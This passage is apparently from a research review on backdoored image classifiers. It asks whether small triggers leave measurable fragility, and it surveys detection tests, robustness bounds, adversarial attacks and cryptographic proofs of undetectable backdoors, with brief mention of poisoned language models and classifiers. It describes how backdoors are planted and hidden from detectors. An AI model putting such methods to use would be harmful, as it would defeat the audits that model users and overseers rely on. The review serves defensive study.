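Clean networks had average scores of 0.31 to 0.58 on three datasets. Networks with five kinds of backdoor scored at most 0.10 on average, and nearly all their predictions went to the target class. Ren and Li correctly identified every network as clean or backdoored, using a threshold chosen from the experiments. The signal was weaker in smaller networks. On traffic signs, the average score for patch backdoors rose from 0.003 with nine convolutional layers to 0.25 with six.

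Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, prove why the input stops affecting a ReLU network's label under strong noise. The class scores have a part that grows in proportion to the noise and a part that depends on the image but never exceeds a fixed size C. For one draw of the noise, let δ be the winning class's lead per unit of noise strength. Once the noise strength exceeds 2C/δ, every image gets the same label. If C = 50 and δ = 2, this happens at noise strengths above 50. The test then measures a bias in the network as a whole, not how close a particular image is to the decision boundary.

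Ren and colleagues also compared noise on activations with noise on images, using ten backdoored ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100. Strong activation noise sent most predictions to the target class, but strong image noise did not. Erichson and colleagues did find a sink with noisy images. The results may differ because Ren and colleagues clipped the noisy images to the normal range of colour values, which limits how far noise can move them. Activation noise gave a weaker signal in vision transformers, where predictions first concentrated on the target class and then spread out again as the noise grew.

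Weak activation noise might reveal more about clean images because the predictions still depend on the input. Ren and colleagues used it to study unusual images and networks trained on random labels, but not to compare clean and backdoored networks.

### What a margin and a Lipschitz constant can guarantee

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, calculate how much a network's weights must change before its answer can change. For one image, let γ be the margin of the correct class over its closest rival, and let L be the most that the scores can change per unit of change in the weights. Any weight change Δθ that alters the answer must satisfy

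γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

The factor √2 appears because the margin is the difference between two scores, and one can fall while the other rises. The answer can't change if the right-hand side is smaller than γ, but it may change if the right-hand side is larger.

Evans and Tanner tested the bound on a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor designed to activate only after someone prunes the network. For one image, the margin was 2.55 and the estimated L was 564. At 10% pruning, the right-hand side of the bound was 1.6, which is below the margin, so the bound guaranteed that the answer would not change. At 11% it rose to 5.4 and the guarantee no longer applied, but the answer didn't change until 17%, when the right-hand side was 73, or 29 times the margin. The guarantee at 10% depends on L, which they estimated from the network's derivatives without proving a limit for all the weights between the original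 and pruned networks.

The smallest weight change that alters the network's answer can be calculated more precisely when only one layer changes, provided that the later layers are locally invertible. For one image, it is the distance that the layer's output has to move, divided by the length of the layer's input. If the output has to move by 2 and the input has length 10, the minimum is 0.2. In a five-layer test network, every weight change that altered the answer was at least as large as the calculated minimum. The closest was 0.110, compared with a minimum of 0.104.

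A similar Lipschitz bound applies to changes in the image, but the two kinds of sensitivity can be very different. In the linear model M = w·x + k, the margin's sensitivity to the weights w is the length of the image x, while its sensitivity to the image is the length of w. The earlier linear models with slopes of 3.8 and 100 therefore respond equally to the same absolute change in their weights, but only the steeper one is fragile to image noise with σ = 0.1. For either kind of change, a high Lipschitz constant reduces the range in which the answer is guaranteed to stay the same, but doesn't prove that a small change will alter it.

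### Trigger size and channel sensitivity

None of these studies varied a trigger's mask size while holding everything else constant. Zheng and colleagues used 3×3 patches on CIFAR-10 and 5×5 patches on TinyImageNet, Evans and Tanner used 4×4 and 8×8 patches on the same two datasets, and Xu and colleagues used 3×3 patches. The other studies used each attack's default trigger.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing attacks by trigger size. It reports the displacement caused by ten attacks and the highest channel Lipschitz bound in the resulting ResNet-18 networks. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the eight attacks that worked on more than 90% of images at the main settings.

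| Attack | Average L2 displacement | Highest channel bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.1 |
| BppAttack | 0.5 | 9.4 |
| Warp (*WaNet*) | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| Grond, a faint optimised trigger | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Patch | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| DFBA, planted by editing weights | 3.0 | 17.8 |
| Blend | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Narcissus, a clean-label attack | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| DFST, a change of image style | 10.8 | 6.2 |

The bounds do not fall from the top of the table to the bottom, as they would if smaller triggers always needed more sensitive channels. The rank correlation between displacement and bound is only about −0.1. BppAttack, which has the smallest displacement, fits the prediction best. Its bound was well above the clean network's on all four datasets that Tajalli and colleagues tested.

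Grond is the clearest exception. Its trigger is also small, but its designers tried to make the backdoor inconspicuous in the weights, and its highest bound is well below the clean network's. This doesn't violate the slope bound, because many channels can each contribute part of the response to the trigger, and later weights can amplify the total.

How an attacker plants the backdoor can matter more than the trigger's size. The patch and DFBA displace images by almost the same amount, but DFBA's bound is nearly three times as high because DFBA puts the whole backdoor into one channel per layer.

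The patch was also larger on Imagenette, which has larger images, with an average displacement of 6.9 compared with 2.8 on CIFAR-10. With 5% poisoning, the backdoored network's bound exceeded the clean network's by 8% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on Imagenette. With 0.3% poisoning, the differences were 31% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on Imagenette. The apparent effect of a larger patch thus reversed between the two poisoning rates, and the datasets also differed in their images and classes.

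## Adversarial attacks on backdoored image classifiers

If small triggers make networks fragile, clean images should lie unusually close to a decision boundary in a backdoored network, perhaps the boundary of the target class. Adversarial attacks can test both predictions. The class an untargeted attack reaches roughly indicates which boundary is near, while a targeted attack's success rate is the share of images it can move into the chosen class within the perturbation budget. Both results need to be compared with those of the same attack on a clean network.

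### Where untargeted attacks end

Abad and colleagues ran both kinds of attack in 2026. They took ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet with 5% or 10% of the images poisoned. They used four triggers, all with class 0 as the target: the white 3×3 patch, a Hello Kitty blend at 20% opacity, the *WaNet* warp, and an input-specific trigger, for which a second network generates a different pattern for each image.

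Untargeted PGD with a budget of 8/255 usually made the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks misclassify images, but class 0 was among the least common wrong predictions. In the ResNet-18 with the warping trigger, only 1% of the adversarial examples were classified as class 0, compared with the 10% expected from an even spread across the ten classes. Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor region is "not near for most inputs".

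That conclusion is plausible, but the test is indirect. PGD keeps raising the loss until its last step, so an image can cross the nearest boundary early and end up in a class farther away. Abad and colleagues also don't report the same breakdown for clean networks, so class 0 may have been a rare wrong prediction even before they added the backdoor.

Earlier experiments gave the opposite result. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) attacked CIFAR-10 networks that had been backdoored with the same kind of warping trigger. More than 40% of the adversarial examples were classified as the backdoor's target class, regardless of which of the ten classes was the target. In a clean network, the misclassifications were spread almost evenly across the classes. They saw the same tendency with blended and striped triggers and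 on traffic signs. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) extended this work in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* and report that the tendency holds for both L2 and L∞ perturbations and for more than one attack algorithm.

In the networks that Mu and colleagues attacked, the warp worked on 99.5% of images and clean accuracy was 94%. For Abad and colleagues, the figures were 60% and 79%. A backdoor that often fails may occupy a smaller region, which an attack is less likely to enter. Mu and colleagues also chose the perturbation settings separately for each backdoor attack, which may have strengthened the pattern. Without a test of both sets of networks under the same settings, it isn't clear how often the target class is the nearest one.

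### Do adversarial examples resemble triggered images?

Niu and colleagues argue that adversarial attacks on a backdoored network tend to produce image changes that act like the backdoor's trigger. They compared features from just before the last layer, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a patch backdoor, the average distance from an adversarial example was 0.97 to the triggered version of the same image and 2.09 to an adversarial example made for a clean network. With a warping backdoor, the distances were 0.90 and 2.64.

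They take this to mean that the trigger and the adversarial perturbation activate the same neurons. However, the shared label could explain some of the similarity, because images that a network assigns to the same class usually have similar features.

Both papers also give a theorem for linear classifiers. It assumes that the clean data leave some input directions unused, as in Manoj and Blum's construction, and that the classifier separates the clean data well. Let P be the pattern added as a trigger, n the number of poisoned examples, K the number of classes and τ the margin on clean training data. With A = n‖P‖² and c = √2·K/(e^τ + K), the share of an adversarial perturbation's length that points along the trigger is at least

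0.41A / √((0.41A)² + (A + c)²)

where 0.41 stands for √2 − 1. For large A the bound levels off at 0.38. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions would typically have a share of about 0.02, so the trigger's direction is heavily favoured. But a share of 0.38 still allows an angle of 67.5° between the perturbation and the trigger. Niu and colleagues call the two "very similar", which is more than the theorem guarantees.

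The guarantee also weakens for very short triggers. With ten classes, τ = 5 and 100 poisoned examples, the bound is 0.38 for a trigger of length 1, 0.36 for length 0.1 and 0.04 for length 0.01. The bound concerns only the perturbation's direction, so a backdoor could turn adversarial perturbations toward the trigger without bringing the decision boundary any closer.

### Aiming at the target class

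Abad and colleagues then aimed PGD directly at class 0. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on backdoored ResNet-18 networks.

| Dataset | Budget | Patch | Blend | Warp | Input-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98 | 97 | 99 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100 | 94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75 | 73 | 83 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32/255 | 98 | 95 | 99 | 82 |
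| TinyImageNet | 8/255 | 34 | 92 | 51 | 11 |
| TinyImageNet | 32/255 | 93 | 98 | 96 | 69 |

With three of the four triggers, nearly every CIFAR-10 image was within 8/255 of class 0. This is compatible with the untargeted result, because other classes can be even closer. Also, the ordinary "airplane" region could be close while the part of class 0 that the backdoor added is far away.

The high rates don't show that the backdoor made the networks more fragile, because Abad and colleagues didn't run targeted PGD on clean networks. They only added the triggers to clean networks' inputs, which produced class 0 about as often as chance. PGD might push a clean network into class 0 just as easily, since ordinary networks have almost no resistance to it. In experiments by Niu and colleagues, a normally trained clean CIFAR-10 network classified 0.01% of attacked images correctly, and a network with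 a blended backdoor classified 0.24% correctly.

Even without that baseline, the input-specific trigger results show that a backdoor can work without making its target class easy to reach with a small perturbation. The trigger worked on 88% of CIFAR-10 images, but targeted PGD at 8/255 reached the target, class 0, for only 22%.

This trigger also changes images the most. On a standard scale of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, its CIFAR-10 images scored 0.01 against their originals, compared with 0.94 for both the patch and the warp. That fits the idea that larger triggers leave the target class farther away, but the TinyImageNet results don't. There the blend altered images the most (0.75, against 0.94 for the patch and the warp), yet class 0 was easiest to reach in the network with the blend.

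### The backdoor direction

A targeted attack may turn a cat into an "airplane" by exploiting features of real airplanes, without using the backdoor at all. To tell these routes apart, Abad and colleagues estimated how a trigger moves an image's features. They ran correctly classified images through the network with and without the trigger, averaged the 512 features before the last layer for each group, and took the difference:

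d = (μ_triggered − μ_clean) / ‖μ_triggered − μ_clean‖

They call d the backdoor direction. To check it, they moved the clean features of 100 CIFAR-10 images along d in a ResNet-18 with the patch backdoor. The average probability of class 0 rose from 7% to about 90% after 0.6 of the distance that the trigger moves the features, and to nearly 100% after the full distance.

A linear last layer would produce this smooth rise. Suppose class 0 begins 5 points behind the correct class and gains 12 points over the full distance. Its lead is −5 at the start, 2.2 at 0.6 of the distance and 7 at the end. With only two classes, softmax converts these leads into probabilities of 0.7%, 90% and 99.9%. The test confirms that d leads to the target class, but it doesn't measure how much the picture has to change to move the features that far.

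Abad and colleagues next built an attack that follows this direction. Within an L∞ budget, it maximises

−ℓ(f(x), c) + β φ(x)·d

where φ(x) is the image's feature vector and β sets how strongly the attack favours d. They call the resulting perturbations alternative triggers. Each one is made for a single image, so it isn't a universal pattern like the white patch.

These perturbations aligned more closely with d than those from ordinary targeted PGD, but they didn't succeed more often. Abad and colleagues report results for both attacks on ResNet-18 at a budget of 32/255, with four triggers and three datasets. The guided attack did slightly worse than PGD in eleven of the twelve cases and tied in the other, although it had 200 steps and PGD had 20. Thus d helps identify which route an attack takes, but these results give no sign that following it makes an attack easier.

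The paper's abstract promises a proof that alternative triggers are inevitable. The body gives an informal argument instead of a formal theorem:

1. The trigger shifts most images' features by a vector that points largely along d.
2. The last layer's weights for the target class have a large component along d, so this shift raises the target's score.
3. Any other change to the image that produces a similar shift raises the score too.
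4. The network compresses thousands of pixel values into 512 features, so many different changes can produce the same shift.

The last step is easiest to see if the feature map is linear. With 3,072 inputs and 512 outputs, there are at least 2,560 independent ways to change the picture without changing its features. Adding any of them to the trigger gives another pattern with the same effect. The shortest such pattern may be the trigger itself, as in the earlier linear example, where the weights pointed exactly along the patch. Alternative triggers are therefore likely to exist, but they are not necessarily small.

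On CIFAR-10, applying *BAN*'s repair step or another repair method cut the original triggers' success rate to between 8% and 21%, but alternative triggers still succeeded 63% to 87% of the time.

### Patches that anyone can build

In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) look for alternative triggers that work on many images, and they also test clean networks. Their method needs neither the original trigger nor the training data. They put a denoiser in front of the network and combine its predictions over many noisy copies of an image, which makes the network harder to fool with meaningless speckle. They then attack this smoothed version with a large L2 budget of 20 or 60. In a backdoored network, the attack tends to produce conspicuous blotches of colour, often in the trigger's colours. A person picks out a blotch, turns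 it into a 30×30 patch and pastes it onto other images.

On all six backdoored networks tested, each trained on a small set of ImageNet classes, the new patches worked better than the planted trigger. In a five-class network, for instance, the best new patch succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 73% for the planted trigger.

Sun and colleagues also gave the task to people with basic knowledge of machine learning, using networks from the TrojAI competitions. Five participants worked from smoothed adversarial examples, and their patches succeeded 97% of the time on backdoored networks and 6% on clean ones. Another five worked from ordinary adversarial examples, and their patches succeeded 80% of the time on backdoored networks and 5% on clean ones.

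This is good evidence that planting one patch trigger makes a network vulnerable to other patches. But the comparison depends on what people can spot. Tao and colleagues used a computer search and found effective small patches in clean networks too, so a clean network may have weaknesses that don't appear as blotches of colour.

"Broken" in the title refers to vulnerability to patches, which can change pixels a great deal. The networks could still withstand slight perturbations of the whole image. The patches made by Sun and colleagues succeeded 82% of the time on average against a later set of TrojAI networks, which had undergone adversarial training, according to *Odyssey* (Edraki, Karim and colleagues, 2020).

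### Measuring the distance in matched networks

Distance to the decision boundary can reveal differences that PGD success rates do not. Edraki and colleagues trained 3,460 networks, about half of them clean and the rest backdoored, on handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and compared this distance between the two groups. The backdoored networks used 47 trigger patterns in total, most covering 1% to 3% of the image, and 15% to 20% of their training images were poisoned.

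They estimated the distances with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a network's predicted class. At each step, DeepFool estimates the distance to every other class's boundary by dividing the margin over that class by the length of the margin's gradient. A class with a margin of 6 and a gradient of length 3 has an estimated distance of 2, so its boundary is nearer than that of a class with a margin of 4 and a gradient of length 1, which has an estimated distance of 4. DeepFool moves the image towards the nearest boundary and repeats the calculation until the predicted class changes.

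The table gives the average L2 distances. "One target" means the trigger sends every class to the same target, "shifted" means it sends each class to a different target, and "mixed" combines the two. The first row comes from TrojAI's practice round, which had only single-target backdoors.

| Dataset | Clean | One target | Shifted | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI practice round | 5.73 | 3.44 | – | – |
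| Handwritten digits | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

With a single target class, clean images were closer to a boundary on all four datasets, as expected from the small-trigger argument. The reduction in distance ranged from 3% on CIFAR-10 to 40% in the practice round. With shifted labels, however, the distance grew by about 6% on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The triggers came from the same collection, so trigger size alone can't explain the results. Edraki and colleagues suggest that triggered images with shifted labels act as a regulariser and make the boundary smoother.

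The small changes are hard to interpret because the published averages combine several architectures and include no measure of spread. Edraki and colleagues describe adding background noise to the images to stop backdoors from activating by accident. If they did this only for the backdoored networks, the noise may have increased the distances.

The distance bound doesn't explain the losses either. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a trigger covering 1% of a CIFAR-10 image can move the image by up to 5.5, about six times the average distance in the clean networks.

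Edraki and colleagues also found that in backdoored networks, the smallest perturbations that reach the decision boundary tend to point in similar directions for different images. Their detector looks for one shared perturbation and flags the network if that perturbation makes it misclassify at least half of the other images. It classified 99% of the CIFAR-10 networks correctly, using a perturbation of length 10. That length is more than ten times the average distance to the boundary, so the result shows that a single pattern can fool the network on many images, but it does not show that a slight perturbation can.

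In *Cassandra*, Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020) hypothesized that fooling a backdoored network takes a smaller universal perturbation than fooling a clean one. They define attack difficulty as the L1 size of a perturbation divided by its success rate, so a perturbation of size 400 that works on 80% of images has a difficulty of 500. A detector trained on these perturbations correctly classified between 92% and 94% of networks on three collections. Adding attack difficulty raised its accuracy on the TrojAI practice round from 85% to 92.5%. Perturbation size therefore helps to distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones, although the accuracy doesn't show how much smaller the perturbations are in backdoored networks.

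Zhang and colleagues also attacked each class with a single gradient step and looked for one that was unusually easy to reach. On networks already known to have backdoors, this method identified the target class correctly 92% to 99% of the time. This supports the view that a backdoor makes its target class easier to reach than the other classes in the same network. Targeted PGD on class 0 alone couldn't show this difference.

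Outside image classification, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* that a backdoor lowered a text classifier's robustness in some tests, but not inevitably.

No published study seems to have measured adversarial distance or gradient length in matched clean and backdoored networks while varying only the trigger's mask size. Edraki and colleagues came closest, finding that larger triggers worked better with a single target class and worse with shifted or mixed labels, but they didn't compare trigger size with distance to the decision boundary.

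## Proofs that a backdoor can leave no measurable fragility

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can build a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example close by, yet no efficient test can tell it from a classifier without the backdoor. If the classifier without the backdoor is robust, the backdoored one looks just as robust. An experiment that varied only the mask size could therefore show how much fragility small triggers usually cause, but not that they always cause measurable fragility.

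A test is efficient here if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Like most modern cryptography, the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution.

### Close to every image but almost impossible to hit

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a checksum, a condition that an input rarely satisfies by chance. For a CIFAR-10 image, suppose an attacker sorts the 3,072 colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255, into 100 groups and secretly picks "odd" or "even" for each group. The backdoor activates only if every group's sum matches the attacker's choice. The chance that a given image matches is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8×10⁻³¹. But anyone who knows the secret can make any image match by changing at most one value per group by 1. With values scaled from 0 to 1, this moves the image by no more than 0.04 in L2 distance.

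The distance bound therefore puts a decision boundary within 0.04 of every image outside the target class. In the linear example with a displacement of 0.1, noise with σ = 0.1 flipped 31% of images. The same noise practically never activates the checksum, because each noisy copy, rounded to whole numbers, has the same tiny chance of matching. A tester who tried a billion copies a second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in 3,000 of finding a match. The gradient at a clean image needn't change either, because an on–off check contributes nothing to it while off.

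The linear model's target region fills half of the input space, while the checksum's consists of isolated points, with some near every image but hardly any volume in total. As a result, slight noise almost always breaks the trigger, so the theorem behind *CBD* gives no useful bound.

### What the tester is allowed to see

Anyone who reads the network's weights can find a checksum, and anyone who collects enough triggered images can work out its secret. Goldwasser and colleagues prevent the second attack with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The backdoored classifier treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen output. Otherwise, it behaves exactly as it would without the backdoor.

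The original and backdoored classifiers differ only on inputs with a valid signature, and finding such an input without the secret key requires forging a signature. PGD, or any other efficient attack, can therefore find only adversarial examples that the original classifier already had. If it had none, the attack finds nothing, even though the backdoor gives every input a nearby adversarial example.

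This backdoor is black-box undetectable, which means that testers who can only submit inputs and read the outputs can't detect it. A tester who reads the weights still can't activate the backdoor, but may notice the signature check. White-box undetectability is stronger, because even a tester who sees the architecture, all the weights and the training data can't tell whether there is a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for two simple kinds of network, in which the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used to set those weights, which gives the weights a faint pattern along a secret direction. Moving an input along that direction activates the backdoor.

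The table compares the three constructions, with d as the number of input values.

| Construction | Classifiers covered | Undetectability | Assumption | Values the trigger changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any | Black-box | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | At most n + 1 bits, for a signature of n bits |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosine units | White-box | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers | About d^(1/c), for any chosen whole number c |
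| Random ReLU features | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | White-box | Finding a hidden cluster in a random graph is hard | Fewer than √d |

The white-box proofs work by contradiction. If a gradient length, a channel's Lipschitz bound or a score under noise differed reliably between backdoored and clean networks, an efficient algorithm could use that measurement to solve the problem the proof assumes is hard. The same argument applies to any efficient test.

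Undetectable backdoors also limit efforts to certify robustness. A reliable certifier must reject a backdoored network in which every input has an adversarial example. If the certifier is efficient and cannot distinguish that network from a robust one, it must reject the robust one almost as often. Goldwasser and colleagues present this result as conditional because it assumes an ideal training method that produces perfectly robust classifiers. The signature construction would hide a backdoor from black-box testers for any such method, but the white-box proofs cover only the two random-feature networks.

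The white-box triggers are small mainly in the number of values they change. With 3,072 input values and c = 3, the Fourier trigger changes about 15 values but has an L2 length of 7.6, so each changed value moves by about 2 on the network's input scale. In the ReLU construction, the trigger's L2 length can be about the same as the input's. The ReLU guarantee is weaker than usual in cryptography, because a tester's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but too slowly to count as negligible.

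### Averaging over noise

A defender can weaken a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues average a classifier's score, which runs from −1 to 1, over many noisy copies of the input. They prove that the averages for two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most 3.84r/σ, where σ is the noise scale, whatever the attacker has done to the network. With σ = 1, a trigger that moves the input by 0.04 can change the average by at most about 0.15. Averaging can also reduce accuracy, and the bound on the added error grows with σ√d, where d is the number of input dimensions.

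An attacker who knows σ can lengthen the trigger or use error-correcting codes to help it survive the noise. But the theorem behind *CBD* implies that a trigger that reliably survives the noise can stay hidden from a noise test only if its displacement is several times σ.

### Extensions to modern image networks

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) adapts the random-ReLU idea to ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. A trained network's features already contain directions that separate one class from another. The attacker strengthens the weights along one of these directions, then searches for a faint pattern that pushes images of one class along that direction into another class.

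Eggen and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair. The table shows the results for six of them, in per cent. The team also applied each trigger to the clean network, to see how much of the attack's success came from the backdoor.

| Network | Source and target class | Trigger success, clean network | Trigger success, backdoored network | Accuracy, clean network | Accuracy, backdoored network |
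|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Deer to horse | 64 | 90 | 94 | 89 |
| ResNet-18 | Ship to truck | 33 | 93 | 94 | 91 |
| ResNet-18 | Basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 19 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Transformer | Car to truck | 91 | 95 | 95 | 94 |
| Transformer | Truck to car | 80 | 90 | 95 | 94 |
| Transformer | Basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 0 | 89 | 99 | 99 |

Many of the triggers already worked fairly well on the clean network, so part of their success comes from ordinary adversarial weakness. In one test on tissue images, ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, although Eggen and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as minimal.

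*Neural Cleanse* did not identify the target class in any of the 16 cases. This is less surprising given that these triggers are meant for images from only one class. Eggen and colleagues also tried pruning the network, clipping its weights and adding noise to them, allowing each defence to reduce clean accuracy by at most five points. The triggers still worked between 35% and 100% of the time.

Two more tests on ResNet-18 with blood cell images show a trade-off like the one the slope bound predicts. Increasing the strength of the added weight pattern from 0.01 to 0.1 raised attack success from 24% to 97% and left clean accuracy at 98%. At a strength of 1, the attack always worked, but clean accuracy fell to 81%. With the strength fixed at 0.1, making the trigger fainter eventually reduced attack success from 100% to 35%.

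Eggen and colleagues didn't measure how well clean images withstood noise or adversarial perturbations, so their results don't show whether the backdoor changed robustness. They conjecture but don't prove that the change to the weights is undetectable when the defender has no clean network for comparison, and the conjecture doesn't cover the trigger.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) give a proof for pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. They compare the backdoored network with a copy of the original that has random noise added to some of its weights. Under a standard hardness assumption, no efficient test can reliably tell the two apart, so any efficient measure of fragility should give similar results for both. Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy copy is no longer a naturally trained network. Choudhary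 and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the copy gives the same answers as the original, provided the original's margins are large enough.

Three existing detectors did only slightly better than chance against this attack. But clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to about 8 points, which a user might notice if they knew the original model's accuracy. The guarantee applies in the limit of very large networks, so it doesn't rule out detection at the sizes tested.

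### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* proves a more general result about backdoors and robustness. For every learning task that an algorithm can learn, at least one of these exists:

- **A watermark:** a backdoor that lets a model's owner recognise stolen copies. The owner can produce ordinary-looking inputs that a thief using the model will often get wrong, but that someone who trained a separate model can answer correctly.
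- **An adversarial defence:** an accurate classifier with an alarm. Whatever inputs an attacker submits, the classifier either answers most of them correctly or raises the alarm.
- **A transferable attack:** a way to produce ordinary-looking inputs that cause errors in any classifier a defender with similar resources could train.

The proof models the watermark's owner and the thief as opponents in a game. If the thief has a good strategy for recognising the owner's special inputs or answering them correctly, a defender can use the same strategy against adversarial inputs. If not, the owner has either a watermark or a transferable attack, which is a set of inputs that also fools people who never had the model.

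The result depends on computing power. As a rule of thumb, a defender needs about the square of the number of steps the attacker uses, so an attack of a million steps could require a defence of a trillion steps. If a defence that large fails, that is evidence that the task has a transferable attack.

The theorem doesn't establish a strict trade-off, because a task can have both a watermark and a defence. The paper constructs such a task, although its watermark is secure only against adversaries with little computing power. It also shows that a defence exists whenever the task has bounded VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the possible classifiers can label in every combination. This defence works even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Transferable attacks are possible only for computationally complex tasks, and the paper's example uses encrypted inputs.

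In all three definitions, the special inputs have to look like ordinary data, but they don't have to be close to particular clean inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't link a trigger's size to a network's robustness.

### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

The attacker builds the undetectable backdoors deliberately, by adding a signature check, controlling the random numbers or editing the weights. These constructions show that a small trigger need not cause measurable fragility, but they provide little evidence about networks that learn a backdoor from ordinary poisoned data.

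*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoned labels alone can't give a trigger rule this kind of protection. If training can learn the rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can repeat the training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, training can't learn it either, so the backdoor doesn't work.

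Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together with the easier rule, but both stayed at chance with the harder rule.

The proof assumes the defender has representative examples of triggered inputs, which may be hard to obtain. It also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor or measuring a network's robustness. A simple rule can still leave clean images unaffected, as the single-ReLU patch detector shows.
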